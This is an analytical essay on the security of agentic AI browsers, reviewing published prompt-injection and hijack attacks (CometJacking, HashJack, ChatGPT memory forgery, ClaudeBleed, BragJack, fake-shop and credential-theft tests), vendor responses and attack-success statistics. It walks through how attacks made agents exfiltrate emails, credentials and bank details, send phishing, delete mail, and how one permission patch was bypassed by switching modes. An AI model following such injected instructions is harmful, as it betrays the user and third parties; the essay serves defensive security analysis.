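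In all nine products tested, the captured process could send the agent forged requests that appeared to come from the user. These requests arrive through the same channel as real ones, so the attack doesn't depend on the model mistaking text on a web page for an instruction from the user. In one demonstration, the attacker used the agent to retrieve a victim's unpublished paper from a conference website.

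The nine products were two open-source browsers and seven extensions, none of them among the seven products in the Washington study. The attacker needs an unpatched browser bug, which is a much harder requirement than posting a comment. But Lee and colleagues counted, on average, at least one published Chrome flaw every two months that could give an attacker this foothold. Trail of Bits adds that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source software underneath Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches.

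In January 2026, Zenity sent OpenAI the sort of report OpenAI had asked for, an end-to-end attack on Atlas, according to SecurityWeek. The user asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X, and a comment under the post led the agent to a malicious page. The agent then opened WhatsApp, read the user's contacts and sent phishing messages to all of them. OpenAI acknowledged the report, but SecurityWeek reported that the problem was still unpatched in August and that no easy patch exists, because the attack uses the agent's intended ability to act across logged-in sites. So the lack of a full attack was probably not the main obstacle to a fix.

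Perplexity's response to a different report suggests that vendors find it easier to block an agent's access to local files than to the user's online accounts. In October 2025, Zenity Labs showed the company how a calendar invitation could make Comet send out files from the user's computer. Perplexity rated the flaw critical and blocked the agent's access to local file addresses in code. Zenity confirmed the fix in February 2026. A browser agent can do most of its work without local files, but blocking its access to Gmail would remove one of the main reasons to use it.

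In *PleaseFix*, a talk on Zenity's research, Bargury (2026) calls Atlas's break with the same-origin policy and similar features of other browsers "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Anthropic classified Zenity's reports on Claude as "informative", which is consistent with that description. But Bargury uses the phrase to criticize the vendors for choosing to give up protections that browser engineers had spent decades building.

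### Trail of Bits' map of the leaks

Trail of Bits' post of January 2026 gives a more general account of how data moves through an agentic browser. It divides the system into four trust zones, areas that should not exchange data without checks:

- the chat context, which includes the conversation and the agent's working state on the user's device
- third-party servers, which usually run the model
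- browsing origins, with each website that the user visits as a separate zone
- the external network, including the attacker's websites

The engineers then name four ways an agent's tools can move data between these zones. In INJECTION, untrusted text enters the chat context. In CTX_IN, private data from a website enters the chat context and may go on to the model company's servers. In CTX_OUT, data leaves the chat context in a request to the outside world. These three closely match the parts of Willison's trifecta. The fourth, REV_CTX_IN, covers changes the agent makes to the user's accounts or browser, such as logging in to a site or adding a page to the history.

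Attackers can do more when they combine these movements. The false story about Gagarin needed only INJECTION. The file also contained instructions to describe it as a document about butterflies, so a user who asked for a summary would have seen nothing odd.

Adding REV_CTX_IN let the engineers log a user in to an attacker's account. Their page contained a login link for that account, and the agent opened it when the user asked for a summary. The user might then enter private information, believing the account was their own. The same combination could fill someone's browsing history with illegal websites.

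To steal data from another site, the engineers combined INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT. The agent opened a service where the user was logged in, read the name in the welcome message and put the name into a web address. Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site under the user's login. The agent's version is worse in one respect, because the agent can read the reply and pass it on, whereas the same-origin policy normally prevents the hostile page from reading it.

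The user's location leaked in a similar way. The engineers had the agent search for nearby restaurants, find the city that appeared most often in the results and send them that city's name. A filter for passwords or account numbers would not have blocked the name of a city.

The post doesn't name the products because the vendors refused coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a company agree on when to publish a flaw. Readers therefore can't check whether the attacks still work. They also can't tell whether Brave or the Washington team tested some of the same browsers, so the post can't safely be added to a count of vulnerable products. It calls one technique "highly effective" but doesn't report how often any of the attacks succeeded. The post is mainly useful for showing how the attacks work, and the Comet audit confirms the central one, theft from a logged-in account, on a named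 product.

One of the attacks stayed within Instagram until the agent sent the data out. The engineers sent an Instagram user a direct message containing hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other conversations and sent them to the attacker. If the agent could type on the page, it could send the data through Instagram's own chat.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* and *SPIDES* (2026) both propose extending something like the same-origin policy to agents. The first presents a system called SOPGuard. *SPIDES*, which proposes a competing system, reports two cases where SOPGuard's rule fits badly. In one, the agent had to copy a product name from one site to another to complete the user's task. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, although the transfer was harmless. In the other, the agent copied a user's private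 recovery email address into a profile field on the same site. SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the address leaked in all 25 runs.

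## What LayerX and other browser-security firms found

Firms that sell browser security have published many of the attacks on agentic browsers. AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, a newsletter article about Comet, Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Codex extension, claims that researchers have broken every such product they tested "using the same class of attack". But its examples include two flaws that did not depend on a model mistaking a web page's text for its user's request. One extension accepted commands from the wrong script, and a programming interface in Comet gave access to the user's computer without asking permission.

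Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, separates implementation bugs, which vendors fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, "which no patch touches". A finding is therefore evidence against agentic browsers in general only if the problem would remain after a fix. Otherwise, it applies only to one version of one product.

### Links that contain a prompt

LayerX, a browser-security firm that Akamai has since bought, published an attack called CometJacking in October 2025. It relies on a Perplexity feature that lets a web address contain a question for the assistant. Opening the address submits the question, much as a link can open a page of search results.

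LayerX wrote a link containing a prompt that told Perplexity's assistant to summarise the user's emails, appointments or contacts, encode the summary in base64 (a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits), and send it to the attacker's server. An unrecognised value in one of the link's settings made the assistant consult its stored memory instead of searching the web. Perplexity had a check to stop sensitive data from leaving, but it did not detect the encoded summary.

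The attack worked only if the user opened the link and had already given the assistant access to email or a calendar. It did not require a malicious page. LayerX says that one of its links copied all the messages in a connected email account and that another collected the user's calendar invitations. The sample prompt in its post covers only material that the assistant had helped to create. LayerX reports no success rate for either version.

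LayerX sent the finding to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". LayerX's post does not mention a fix.

The Hacker News (2025) called CometJacking a prompt injection and quoted Michelle Levy, LayerX's head of security research, on "hijacking the agent that already has the keys". The label fits loosely. In Brave's attack on Comet, the model mistook a Reddit comment for a request. CometJacking instead sent the attacker's words through a channel meant for the user's own questions, so even a model that perfectly separated requests from page text would have followed them. Perplexity could close that channel with ordinary code, for example by showing the question and waiting for the user to press Enter. The weakness in the outgoing check is harder to fix, because an attacker who can't use base64 can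 choose another encoding.

In *HashJack*, published by the network-security company Cato Networks on 25 November 2025, Simonovich (2025) put the attacker's text in a different part of the web address, the fragment. The fragment is the text after a # sign at the end of an address, and it usually tells the browser where on the page to scroll. Browsers do not send it to the website, but some agentic browsers included it when they passed the page's address to the model.

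An attacker could therefore take a bank's real address, add a # and some instructions, and send the link to a customer. The link would open the bank's real, unaltered page, and the instructions would not appear in the bank's logs or a company's network monitoring. The instructions would take effect when the customer asked the assistant a question, such as what new services the bank offered.

Simonovich tested this on demonstration sites with Comet, Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome. All three assistants included the attacker's material in their answers, such as a false support number, invented stock-market news and a changed medicine dose. Edge asked for confirmation before opening the attacker's links, and Chrome often turned them into Google searches. Only Comet sent data out. When the user asked about a loan, it fetched a URL on the attacker's server that contained the user's name,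 account number, transaction history and contact details. The same prompts did not work on Claude for Chrome or Atlas.

The three vendors gave very different answers:

- Microsoft received the report on 20 August 2025, confirmed the problem on 12 September and reported a fix on 27 October. It said it had also looked for similar variants and addressed them.
- Perplexity received it on 30 July. Simonovich could not reach the company and opened a case through Bugcrowd, a service that handles reports of security flaws. Bugcrowd closed the case as "Not Applicable" on 19 August, then reopened it after he supplied more scenarios. On 10 October Perplexity acknowledged that it had mishandled the report, and the case received the highest severity rating. The final fix came on 18 November.
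- Google reproduced the behaviour within two days of the report of 23 August, but did not treat it as a vulnerability. A second Google team marked it "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" on 3 October, and the issue was still open when Cato published.

Google had some grounds for a lower rating than Perplexity's, since Gemini only displayed text while Comet sent away bank details. But "intended behaviour" is a strange description of an assistant giving out a stranger's phone number as the bank's. Checking the address bar, a common defence against phishing, doesn't help against this attack because the user is on the bank's real site.

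The episode also weakens Perplexity's answer to LayerX. Perplexity marked CometJacking "Not Applicable" about a week after giving HashJack the same verdict, and it later accepted that the HashJack verdict was wrong.

A browser can block HashJack completely, however the attack is worded, by removing the fragment before the model sees the address. It isn't clear whether Anthropic and OpenAI had done this or whether their models read the instructions and ignored them, in which case a differently worded version might have worked. Removing the fragment would still leave the model just as open to instructions in the page itself. HashJack is a bug that gives attackers one more way to feed instructions to the model, and no vendor has solved that broader problem.

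### A forged request to ChatGPT's memory

On 27 October 2025, six days after OpenAI released Atlas, LayerX published what it called the browser's first vulnerability. The flaw was in ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts and preferences from a user's conversations for use in later ones.

The attack is a cross-site request forgery, the old web attack to which Trail of Bits compared its own work. LayerX describes it in these steps:

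1. The user is logged in to ChatGPT, so the browser holds a cookie that identifies them.
2. The user clicks a link to a malicious page.
3. The page makes the browser send a request to ChatGPT. The browser attaches the cookie, and ChatGPT handles the request as the user's own.
4. The request writes hidden instructions into the user's ChatGPT memory.
5. ChatGPT follows those instructions the next time the user asks for something relevant.

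The attack works even if no agent reads the malicious page. Because the memory is tied to the account, the instructions also carry over to the user's other browsers and computers, including from a home machine to one at work.

In LayerX's demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT for help with a program, and ChatGPT wrote a script that included a command to fetch more code from the attacker's server. LayerX calls this remote code execution, which normally means that an attacker can run programs on someone's computer from afar, but here the user still had to run the script. ChatGPT also showed a warning, which LayerX considered easy to miss, and LayerX accepts that ChatGPT might block other attempts.

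LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and left the technical details an attacker would need to copy it out of its public post. That was responsible, but it also means other researchers can't use the post to check the forged request. The post records no reply or fix from OpenAI.

The finding is weak evidence against agentic browsers. The flaw affected ChatGPT users in every browser, and Atlas made it worse mainly by keeping its users logged in to ChatGPT by default. Web developers have known for many years how to prevent forged requests. A site can put a secret value in each genuine form and reject any request without it, and the same-origin policy stops the attacker's page from reading that value. OpenAI could close this route by protecting the request that writes to memory. Attackers could still poison memory through the pages an agent reads, and that risk is specific to agents.

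### How many phishing pages Atlas stopped

The same post contains LayerX's most quoted result, that Atlas stopped six (5.8%) of 103 attacks taken from the live web. In LayerX's earlier tests, Edge stopped 53%, Chrome 47%, and the agentic browsers Comet and Genspark 7% each. Dia, the Browser Company's AI browser, did about as well as Chrome.

LayerX concluded that Atlas users were "nearly 90% more vulnerable" to phishing than users of other browsers. Atlas let through 94.2% of the pages, compared with 53% for Chrome and 47% for Edge. That is 78% more than Chrome and about 100% more than Edge, so "nearly 90%" is roughly the average of the two, not a user's chance of being harmed. The test counted pages the browser displayed, not people who typed in a password.

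LayerX omits much of its method. It doesn't say what counts as a stop, so readers can't tell how it counted a warning that the user could dismiss or a page that had already gone offline. It describes the sample as "web vulnerabilities and phishing attacks" in one place and as phishing in another. It also doesn't list the pages or explain how it chose them, so another laboratory couldn't repeat exactly the same test.

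LayerX also tested Atlas after the other browsers, which makes the results harder to compare. Phishing pages tend to be short-lived, and browsers block them largely by checking addresses against lists of known bad sites. If LayerX reused its old pages, there had been more time for them to be added to those lists, which should have helped Atlas. If it collected new ones, Atlas was tested on a different sample from the other browsers.

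None of this seems likely to explain the whole gap between Atlas's six pages in 103 and about half. With a sample of that size, Atlas's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. Atlas and Comet differ by only about one page in a hundred, which is too little to call Atlas the worst of the group.

The test still supports a narrower conclusion than its place in the debate suggests. It measured the filters that protect people who open malicious pages, and did not test any agent's decisions. Dia's result indicates that an AI browser can have a filter as good as Chrome's, and a vendor can improve a poor filter without changing the model or the agent's access to accounts. But about half the pages got past Chrome and Edge too, so even with a good filter, an agent would have to handle many fraudulent pages unaided.

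### Malicious extensions

An attacker with an extension in the user's browser can sometimes give the agent commands directly. LayerX demonstrated this on Claude in Chrome with an attack it called ClaudeBleed, published on 7 May 2026. According to AI Central, Anthropic's extension accepted commands from any script running on the claude.ai website without checking whether Anthropic had written it. Another extension could insert such a script, and CyberScoop reported that it needed no special permissions to do so.

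LayerX's test extension got Claude to find a Google Drive file labelled "Top Secret" and share it with an outside address. It also had Claude summarise private Gmail messages and then delete the evidence. Anthropic released a patch on 6 May that added permission prompts for sensitive actions. Within three hours, LayerX got around it by switching Claude to "Act without asking" mode, in which the prompts did not appear.

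According to this account, the patch checked what Claude did after receiving a forged command, but the original mistake was accepting the command. A firmer fix would verify who sent it. That is a conventional programming task, so the failed patch is better evidence about Anthropic's first attempt than about whether anyone can build a safe agent. As with Fellou, though, the attacker could turn off the confirmation prompt.

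In September 2026, Gal Weizman of the security firm Forever Security published BragJack, which applied a similar idea to five products. Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), a detailed account in Russian, explains the weakness they share. A privileged part of the browser can read files, take screenshots or act on pages, and it takes commands from a web page that the vendor controls. Weizman's extension altered that trusted page and sent commands from it.

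The extension needed permission to change pages and redirect network requests. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* notes that ad blockers commonly have both permissions. After the user installed the extension, the attack required no further clicks.

Weizman calls the technique "prompt forcing". His extension supplied the whole prompt instead of hiding instructions in a page, so the agent received it as a legitimate request. Ankura (2026) adds in a security bulletin that the model's safeguards do not treat the attack as untrusted content. Training a model to resist hostile web pages would therefore do little to stop this attack.

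| Product | Weakness that the extension used | What the extension could reach | Bounty | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | A script loaded by the Gemini panel | Local files, page contents and screenshots; potentially the camera and microphone | $7,000 | Chrome 143.0.7499.192, January 2026 |
| Comet | A Perplexity test site that the agent still trusted | Local files, browsing history and screenshots; full control of the agent | $7,000 | Patched, according to Ankura |
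| Edge with Copilot | A leftover marketing page, and a timing flaw in the switch between "Think" and "Do" modes | Control of the agent | $5,000 | Edge 150.0.4078.48, July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | A variant of the same technique | Emails and data shown by the agent | $900 | Patched, according to Ankura |
| Claude in Chrome | A trusted marketing page that could pass prompts to the side panel | Emails and data shown by the agent | $600 | Patched, according to Ankura |

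The accounts differ on which flaws were fixed. Ankura says that the vendors patched them, while Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, credits Google and Microsoft with patches and says only that the other vendors paid bounties. The fixes for Comet, Neon and Claude in Chrome are therefore less certain than those for Chrome and Edge. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, had already described the Chrome flaw after Google fixed it in January, so it should not be counted as a new discovery.

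Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* describes the Comet demonstration, in which the agent opened the test account's five latest emails, summarised them and sent the summary to another address. An extension with permission to change every page can already read an inbox that the user has open, but the agent saves the attacker some work and may make the theft harder to detect. Weizman's access to local files in Chrome and Comet is a larger gain for an attacker, because browsers normally keep extensions away from those files. The most bounty money also went to the flaws that exposed files.

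Nobody has reported a real attack using BragJack. It requires a malicious extension, which is a serious limit, but attackers have distributed such extensions before. In *AiFrame*, Zargarov describes LayerX research that found 30 extensions posing as AI assistants, with more than 260,000 users between them. The Chrome Web Store had given several of them its "Featured" label. Their makers could change the extensions' behaviour from a remote server after the store had reviewed them. Microsoft investigated another group of fake AI assistants that had reportedly reached about 900,000 installations, and found activity in more than 20,000 organisations. These extensions collected web pages or conversations with chatbots. They did not need to hijack an agent to do this, but an extension with the right permissions and that many users could be updated to try.

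An extension can also imitate the agent instead of commanding it. In October 2025, the security firm SquareX showed that a malicious extension could draw a false AI sidebar over the real one. The user types a request into the attacker's panel and may follow the instructions it returns. In an article on spoofing attacks against Atlas and other browsers, TechRadar warned that false interfaces could collect passwords and login tokens, and called for browsers to verify their own interfaces and for stricter vetting of extensions. Both would help regardless of how well the model resists manipulation, because the real model never receives the request.

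In November 2025, researchers disclosed that an interface in Perplexity's Comet browser gave system-level access to the user's computer without explicit permission. According to AI Central, Perplexity disabled the interface after the disclosure but did not announce the change.

### How much the bugs prove together

A long list of repaired flaws is poor evidence on its own that agentic browsers can't be made safe. Ordinary browsers have security bugs too, which their makers constantly patch, and no one concludes from this that web browsing is unsafe in principle. The list also contains some double counting, as the Chrome flaw shows, and Comet appears on it far more often than most of its competitors.

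The bugs do support the more modest criticism that several vendors let a powerful agent put too much trust in web pages that other software could alter. Trent attributes BragJack to poor isolation between extensions and privileged agents, and Trail of Bits writes of "essentially starting the security journey over again" with browser agents. Five companies making similar mistakes suggests that the field is immature, which is a reason to wait before using the products. Forever Security has since found related problems in the browsers built into five coding assistants, and two of them remained unfixed on 29 October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026).

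An agent also makes an ordinary bug more useful to an attacker. The clearest case is HashJack, a technique that produced misleading text in Edge and Chrome but leaked account details in Comet.

Borah goes further, writing that two patch cycles for browser agents in 2026 brought "no reduction in exposure". That is too strong, because users who have the patched extension are no longer exposed to the flaw it fixed. But the agent can still reach the same accounts, so the next flaw will give an attacker the same access.

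### Scams and hijacks that need no software bug

Some of the firms' tests did not depend on a coding error. Guardio, which makes software to protect people from online fraud, published tests of Comet in August 2025. Its researchers built a fake Walmart shop and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs the agent refused or left the checkout to the user, but in others it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase. Guardio also sent a fake bank email, and the agent opened the link and led the user to a real phishing page.

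The attacker needed only a believable shop or email, and a user whose browser held payment details. The shop did not have to contain hidden instructions, because the user had asked the agent to buy a watch. A defence that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, such as Brave's alignment checker, would find that the purchase matched the request.

People also fall for fake shops, and Guardio did not measure how often they would have bought from this one, so its tests don't establish that an agent is easier to cheat than its user. They do show that a user who lets an agent complete the checkout alone loses the chance to notice an odd address or an implausible price before paying. Blocklists will catch some fraudulent shops, and requiring the user to approve every payment would restore the human check, though it would be less convenient.

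LayerX's June 2026 "BioShocking" study is stronger evidence about agentic browsers as a category. LayerX tested prompt injection on Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Chrome extension. All six copied login credentials and passed them to the attacker, according to TweakTown's *Security researchers trick AI browsers into revealing passwords using BioShock-inspired prompt injection*. LayerX ran the study in a controlled test environment, so there were no outside victims.

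The six products come from six companies, so a shared coding mistake is unlikely to explain why they all failed the same way. All six have a model that reads untrusted pages and an agent that can use the user's logins, and training against this particular attack would change neither. The attack succeeded on every product, but that doesn't show how many attempts each one took.

Zenity's attacks through ordinary emails, invitations and posts worked on Atlas, Comet and Claude in Chrome. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the firm showed that it could also take over Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge, Notebookcheck reported. Together, the two firms got an attack to work on eight products, including those of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have more money and staff for security than almost any other software makers.

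## How low the success rate of attacks would have to be

A defence that relies on a model's judgement stops only some attacks. The critics' third claim is that stopping even a large share of them isn't enough, because attackers can keep trying.

An attacker whose page fails can reword it until a version works, or leave it online for thousands of agents to read. Anthropic concedes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document reporting its tests of the model) that one malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to pick a target.

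### The figure Willison called catastrophic

The dispute started with figures that Anthropic published in *Piloting Claude in Chrome* in August 2025, from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before the company added its new mitigations and 11.2% afterwards. In one early successful attack, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for old messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking.

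Anthropic also tested four types of attack that only work in a browser, with instructions hidden in places such as invisible form fields, web addresses and tab titles. The mitigations cut the success rate on this smaller set from 35.7% to 0%. That work may be one reason HashJack, which hides instructions in a web address, failed against Claude three months later.

The post doesn't report the number of attempts per case or whether the attackers could adjust to Claude's responses. Since 11.2% of 123 isn't a whole number, Anthropic probably ran at least some cases more than once. It ran all of them in an "autonomous mode" that it did not recommend, so people on the default settings had some chance to refuse a bad action.

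In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) called Anthropic's approach the most "open-eyed" he had seen, but he called the 11.2% attack success rate a "catastrophic failure rate" because he had trouble imagining how releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. The default settings did not reassure him, because he thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks.

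His objection makes two claims. The modest one is that an 11.2% success rate was too high. Anthropic more or less agreed, since it limited the pilot to 1,000 users and said it wanted the rate much closer to zero. The stronger claim is that any rate above zero is too high, so no improvement short of perfection would be enough.

### From 11.2% to zero, on changing tests

Anthropic has published new figures several times since. The 2026 rows below are for models that reason at length before acting.

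| Date | Model | Attacker | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | Not stated | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Adaptive program combining known techniques | 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 in each of 129 environments | 31.5% | 0.5% |
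| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 in each of 129 environments | 3.7% | 0% |
| Later in 2026 | Fable 5 | Attacks by professional red-teamers | Not stated | Not stated | 0.3% |

The November figures come from a post in which Anthropic wrote that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk". Most of that improvement came from the safeguards around the model. With the old safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the older Sonnet 4. The new safeguards brought both rates down to 2% or less.

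The rates don't form a single trend, because the attacks got stronger. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company retired its original test once the attack success rate against its newest models fell to 0%, even without extra safeguards. It then tested Opus 4.5, with the best safeguards of November 2025, against attacks by professional red-teamers. Of the attacks that reached the model, 16.7% succeeded, compared with 1.4% in the earlier test. Opus 4.5 reasoned at length only in the later test, which may account for some of the difference, but stronger attacks were the main reason a product that had looked nearly safe now looked worse than the 2025 pilot.

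This is the best evidence for the critics' third claim, and it comes from a vendor. An attack success rate measures how one defence performs against one set of attacks, and a user cannot know which attacks they will encounter on the web.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took the zero for Opus 5 as a sign that the problem may be solved. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Cherny's claim is modest and well supported, at least for the Opus line, where the success rate of attacks on the bare model fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. (Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had an even lower rate of 0.93%.) The Decoder's reading needs more evidence than the test can provide.

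Part of the problem is sample size. Ten attempts in each of 129 environments makes 1,290 attempts. If these were independent, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as 0.23%, at the 95% confidence level. But attempts in the same environment have a lot in common, so they are not independent. If we count environments instead, attackers might still be able to break into about 2.3% of similar ones within ten tries.

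The more serious uncertainty is whether anyone tailored the attacks to Opus 5. Anthropic calls the test adaptive and warns in the same system card that fixed sets of known attacks give "a false sense of security". But it describes the browser test as a curated collection of high-quality attacks and doesn't say which model the red-teamers targeted when they wrote them. If it was an older model, the zero result shows that Opus 5 with its safeguards resists attacks designed for its predecessors.

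Anthropic argues that its tests are, if anything, harsher than reality, because real attackers don't know the details of the system they are attacking and repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. This argument is fair for a company's private system but weaker for a browser extension that comes with every paid plan, because an attacker can subscribe and practise on their own copy. Anthropic might spot the practice on its servers, though.

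The zero success rate also depends on "auto mode", which adds two checks. Probes look for injected instructions in what the model reads, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions before they run. Anthropic says the two "fail independently", so an attack has to get past both. However, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says the classifier can see the latest screenshot, so a hostile page can reach it directly, which it can't do with Brave's alignment checker. In the test, no attack got past both checks against Opus 5, and one of the 1,290 attempts did against Opus 4.8.

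Automatic approval is now the default in the version of the extension's side panel that runs on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks. The success rate of attacks under automatic approval therefore matters more than it did in 2025, because it now applies to normal use, whereas the 2025 figure was for an autonomous mode that few people were supposed to use.

### The other vendors' figures

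VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four AI developers in spring 2026 and found no common standard. Anthropic's 31.5% was the highest published rate, mainly because the others had published nothing comparable. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, down from 0.998 for its predecessor. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, the success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Google claimed better resistance for Gemini 3 but gave no number. Neither company's disclosure covered a browser agent, so the critics' third claim can't be checked for Atlas or Chrome with Gemini as it can for Claude.

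Perplexity has released BrowseSafe, an open detector that scans web pages for injected instructions before the agent acts on them. Its score isn't comparable to the rates above, because a page that gets past the detector still has to fool the model. If a detector misses one attack in ten, fewer than one in ten may succeed. A high detection rate on a fixed collection of pages also has the weakness Anthropic warns about. Because the detector is open, outsiders can check Perplexity's claims, but attackers can also test their pages in private until one passes.

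The closest thing to a common benchmark is one that Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models for weaknesses, built with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers, including Anthropic. It uses 1,130 attacks from a red-teaming competition, selected because they worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

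Anthropic published those results, which favour its own model. Claude ran without its extra safeguards, while the rivals' public versions may have had some, so the setup doesn't seem to favour Claude. But the benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a computer's desktop, and performance on one kind of task is a poor guide to performance on another. VentureBeat reviewed the tests of the earlier Opus 4.6 and found that attacks in one coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a desktop, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and attackers given 200 attempts succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards.

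Security firms have also attacked Claude's browser agent. LayerX got login credentials out of it in June 2026, the month after Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 0.5%. Zenity Labs' threat analysis *Claude in Chrome* describes the model's safety instructions as "soft boundaries" that a skilled attacker can get past. In one of its tests, Claude proposed a plan to summarise a page, then opened Wikipedia, which was not in the plan. In a follow-up, Zenity Labs used instructions hidden in an email to take over the user's accounts on several platforms.

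The demonstrations are consistent with a low success rate. At a rate of 0.5%, one attempt in 200 succeeds on average, and a research team can easily make 200 attempts. But the demonstrations do show that a low rate gives little protection from a patient attacker. To dispute Anthropic's figure of 0%, a firm would have to attack the same model in auto mode and report its failures along with its successes.

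### A worked example

Suppose that every hostile page has the same chance, p, of hijacking an agent that reads it, and that what happens on one page has no bearing on the next. The agent gets past one hostile page with probability 1 − p, and past n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one hijack is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For ten hostile pages, this is about 70% at Anthropic's original rate of 11.2%, and about 10% at a rate of 1%.

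Most pages are harmless, though. Let q be the share of all pages that are hostile. The chance that any given page hijacks the agent is then p × q, because the page has to be hostile and the attack has to work. Over N pages, the chance of at least one hijack is:

1 − (1 − pq)^N

If q is 1 in 10,000 and N is 10,000, the chance of a hijack is about 11% at the original rate and 1% at the lower one. Both values are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. An agent reading 27 pages a day would reach 10,000 in about a year. For a million users, 1% is roughly 10,000 people. A rate of 0.23%, which is consistent with the zero for Opus 5, would mean about 2,300.

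These totals depend as much on q as on p. If one page in a million were hostile instead of one in 10,000, the total would fall from 10,000 people to about 100.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true of real attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a Gray Swan test of that model found a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts would have given about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Some targets probably fall quickly while others resist almost everything, so repeating similar attacks gains less than the formula predicts.

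An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption in the other direction, because p rises as the attacker learns from each failure. Red-teamers raised the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 1.4% to 16.7% while the product stayed the same.

Hijacks of different users are linked too, because everyone with the same product has the same model. The average number of hijacks per user is N × p × q whether or not the attacks are independent, but the hijacks would probably come in clusters. A vendor might see almost none for months, then many at once after someone found a wording that worked and posted it on a popular site.

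### Expected harm instead of a zero rate

Willison's strong claim sets a standard that people don't apply to ordinary browsers, which also let many phishing pages through. A defender of agentic browsers can argue for weighing the agent's value to its user against the expected harm, which is the expected number of hijacks multiplied by the average loss from each.

Anthropic measured a success rate of 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in auto mode. At that rate, and with the values assumed above, a user should expect 0.0008 hijacks a year. If the average hijack costs $1,000, the expected loss is 80 cents a year, compared with $112 at the original 11.2%. Many people would accept an expected loss of 80 cents a year to avoid doing their expense reports. Willison's closely watched use of Claude in Chrome on his Cloudflare account makes more sense if the standard is a low expected loss than if it is a success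 rate of zero.

I've no quarrel with the arithmetic, but most of its inputs are missing.

The success rate, p, would have to be measured using attackers who adapt to the current version of the product. The share of hostile pages, q, matters just as much, and the rate of criminal attacks on real users so far is only a rough guide to it. Writing hostile pages for agents becomes more profitable as more people use agents, so q could rise even while vendors reduce p.

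The average loss can also be misleading. If a hijack exposes a company's internal systems and costs $100,000, the same rate of 0.0008 hijacks per employee a year means an average loss of $80 per employee, but a company with 10,000 such employees should expect eight hijacks a year. Anthropic says the few attacks that beat Fable 5's safeguards were all in "low-severity scenarios". That is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic doesn't define low severity or describe the scenarios.

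Some of the loss falls on people who never chose to use an agent. When Zenity's attack on Atlas sent phishing messages to everyone in a user's WhatsApp contacts, those contacts bore part of the risk without getting any of the convenience. A full estimate of the loss caused by agents would include harm to people like them and subtract what the user would have lost to scams while browsing without an agent. Anthropic's tests don't include this comparison.

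On its help page, Anthropic cites a success rate below 0.08%, warns that "the risk is not zero", and strongly advises against using the extension for bank accounts, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data. Following this advice reduces the expected harm whatever the true rate is, because a hijack does less damage, but the user also gives up many of the tasks for which an agent with their logins would be most useful.

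## Gartner's advice that companies block AI browsers

Unlike someone at home, a company has to decide for all its employees whether an agent's convenience is worth the risk, and some of the data at stake belongs to its customers. On 1 December 2025, Gartner analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts advised companies to block AI browsers for the time being. They wrote their report, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, for chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's computer security.

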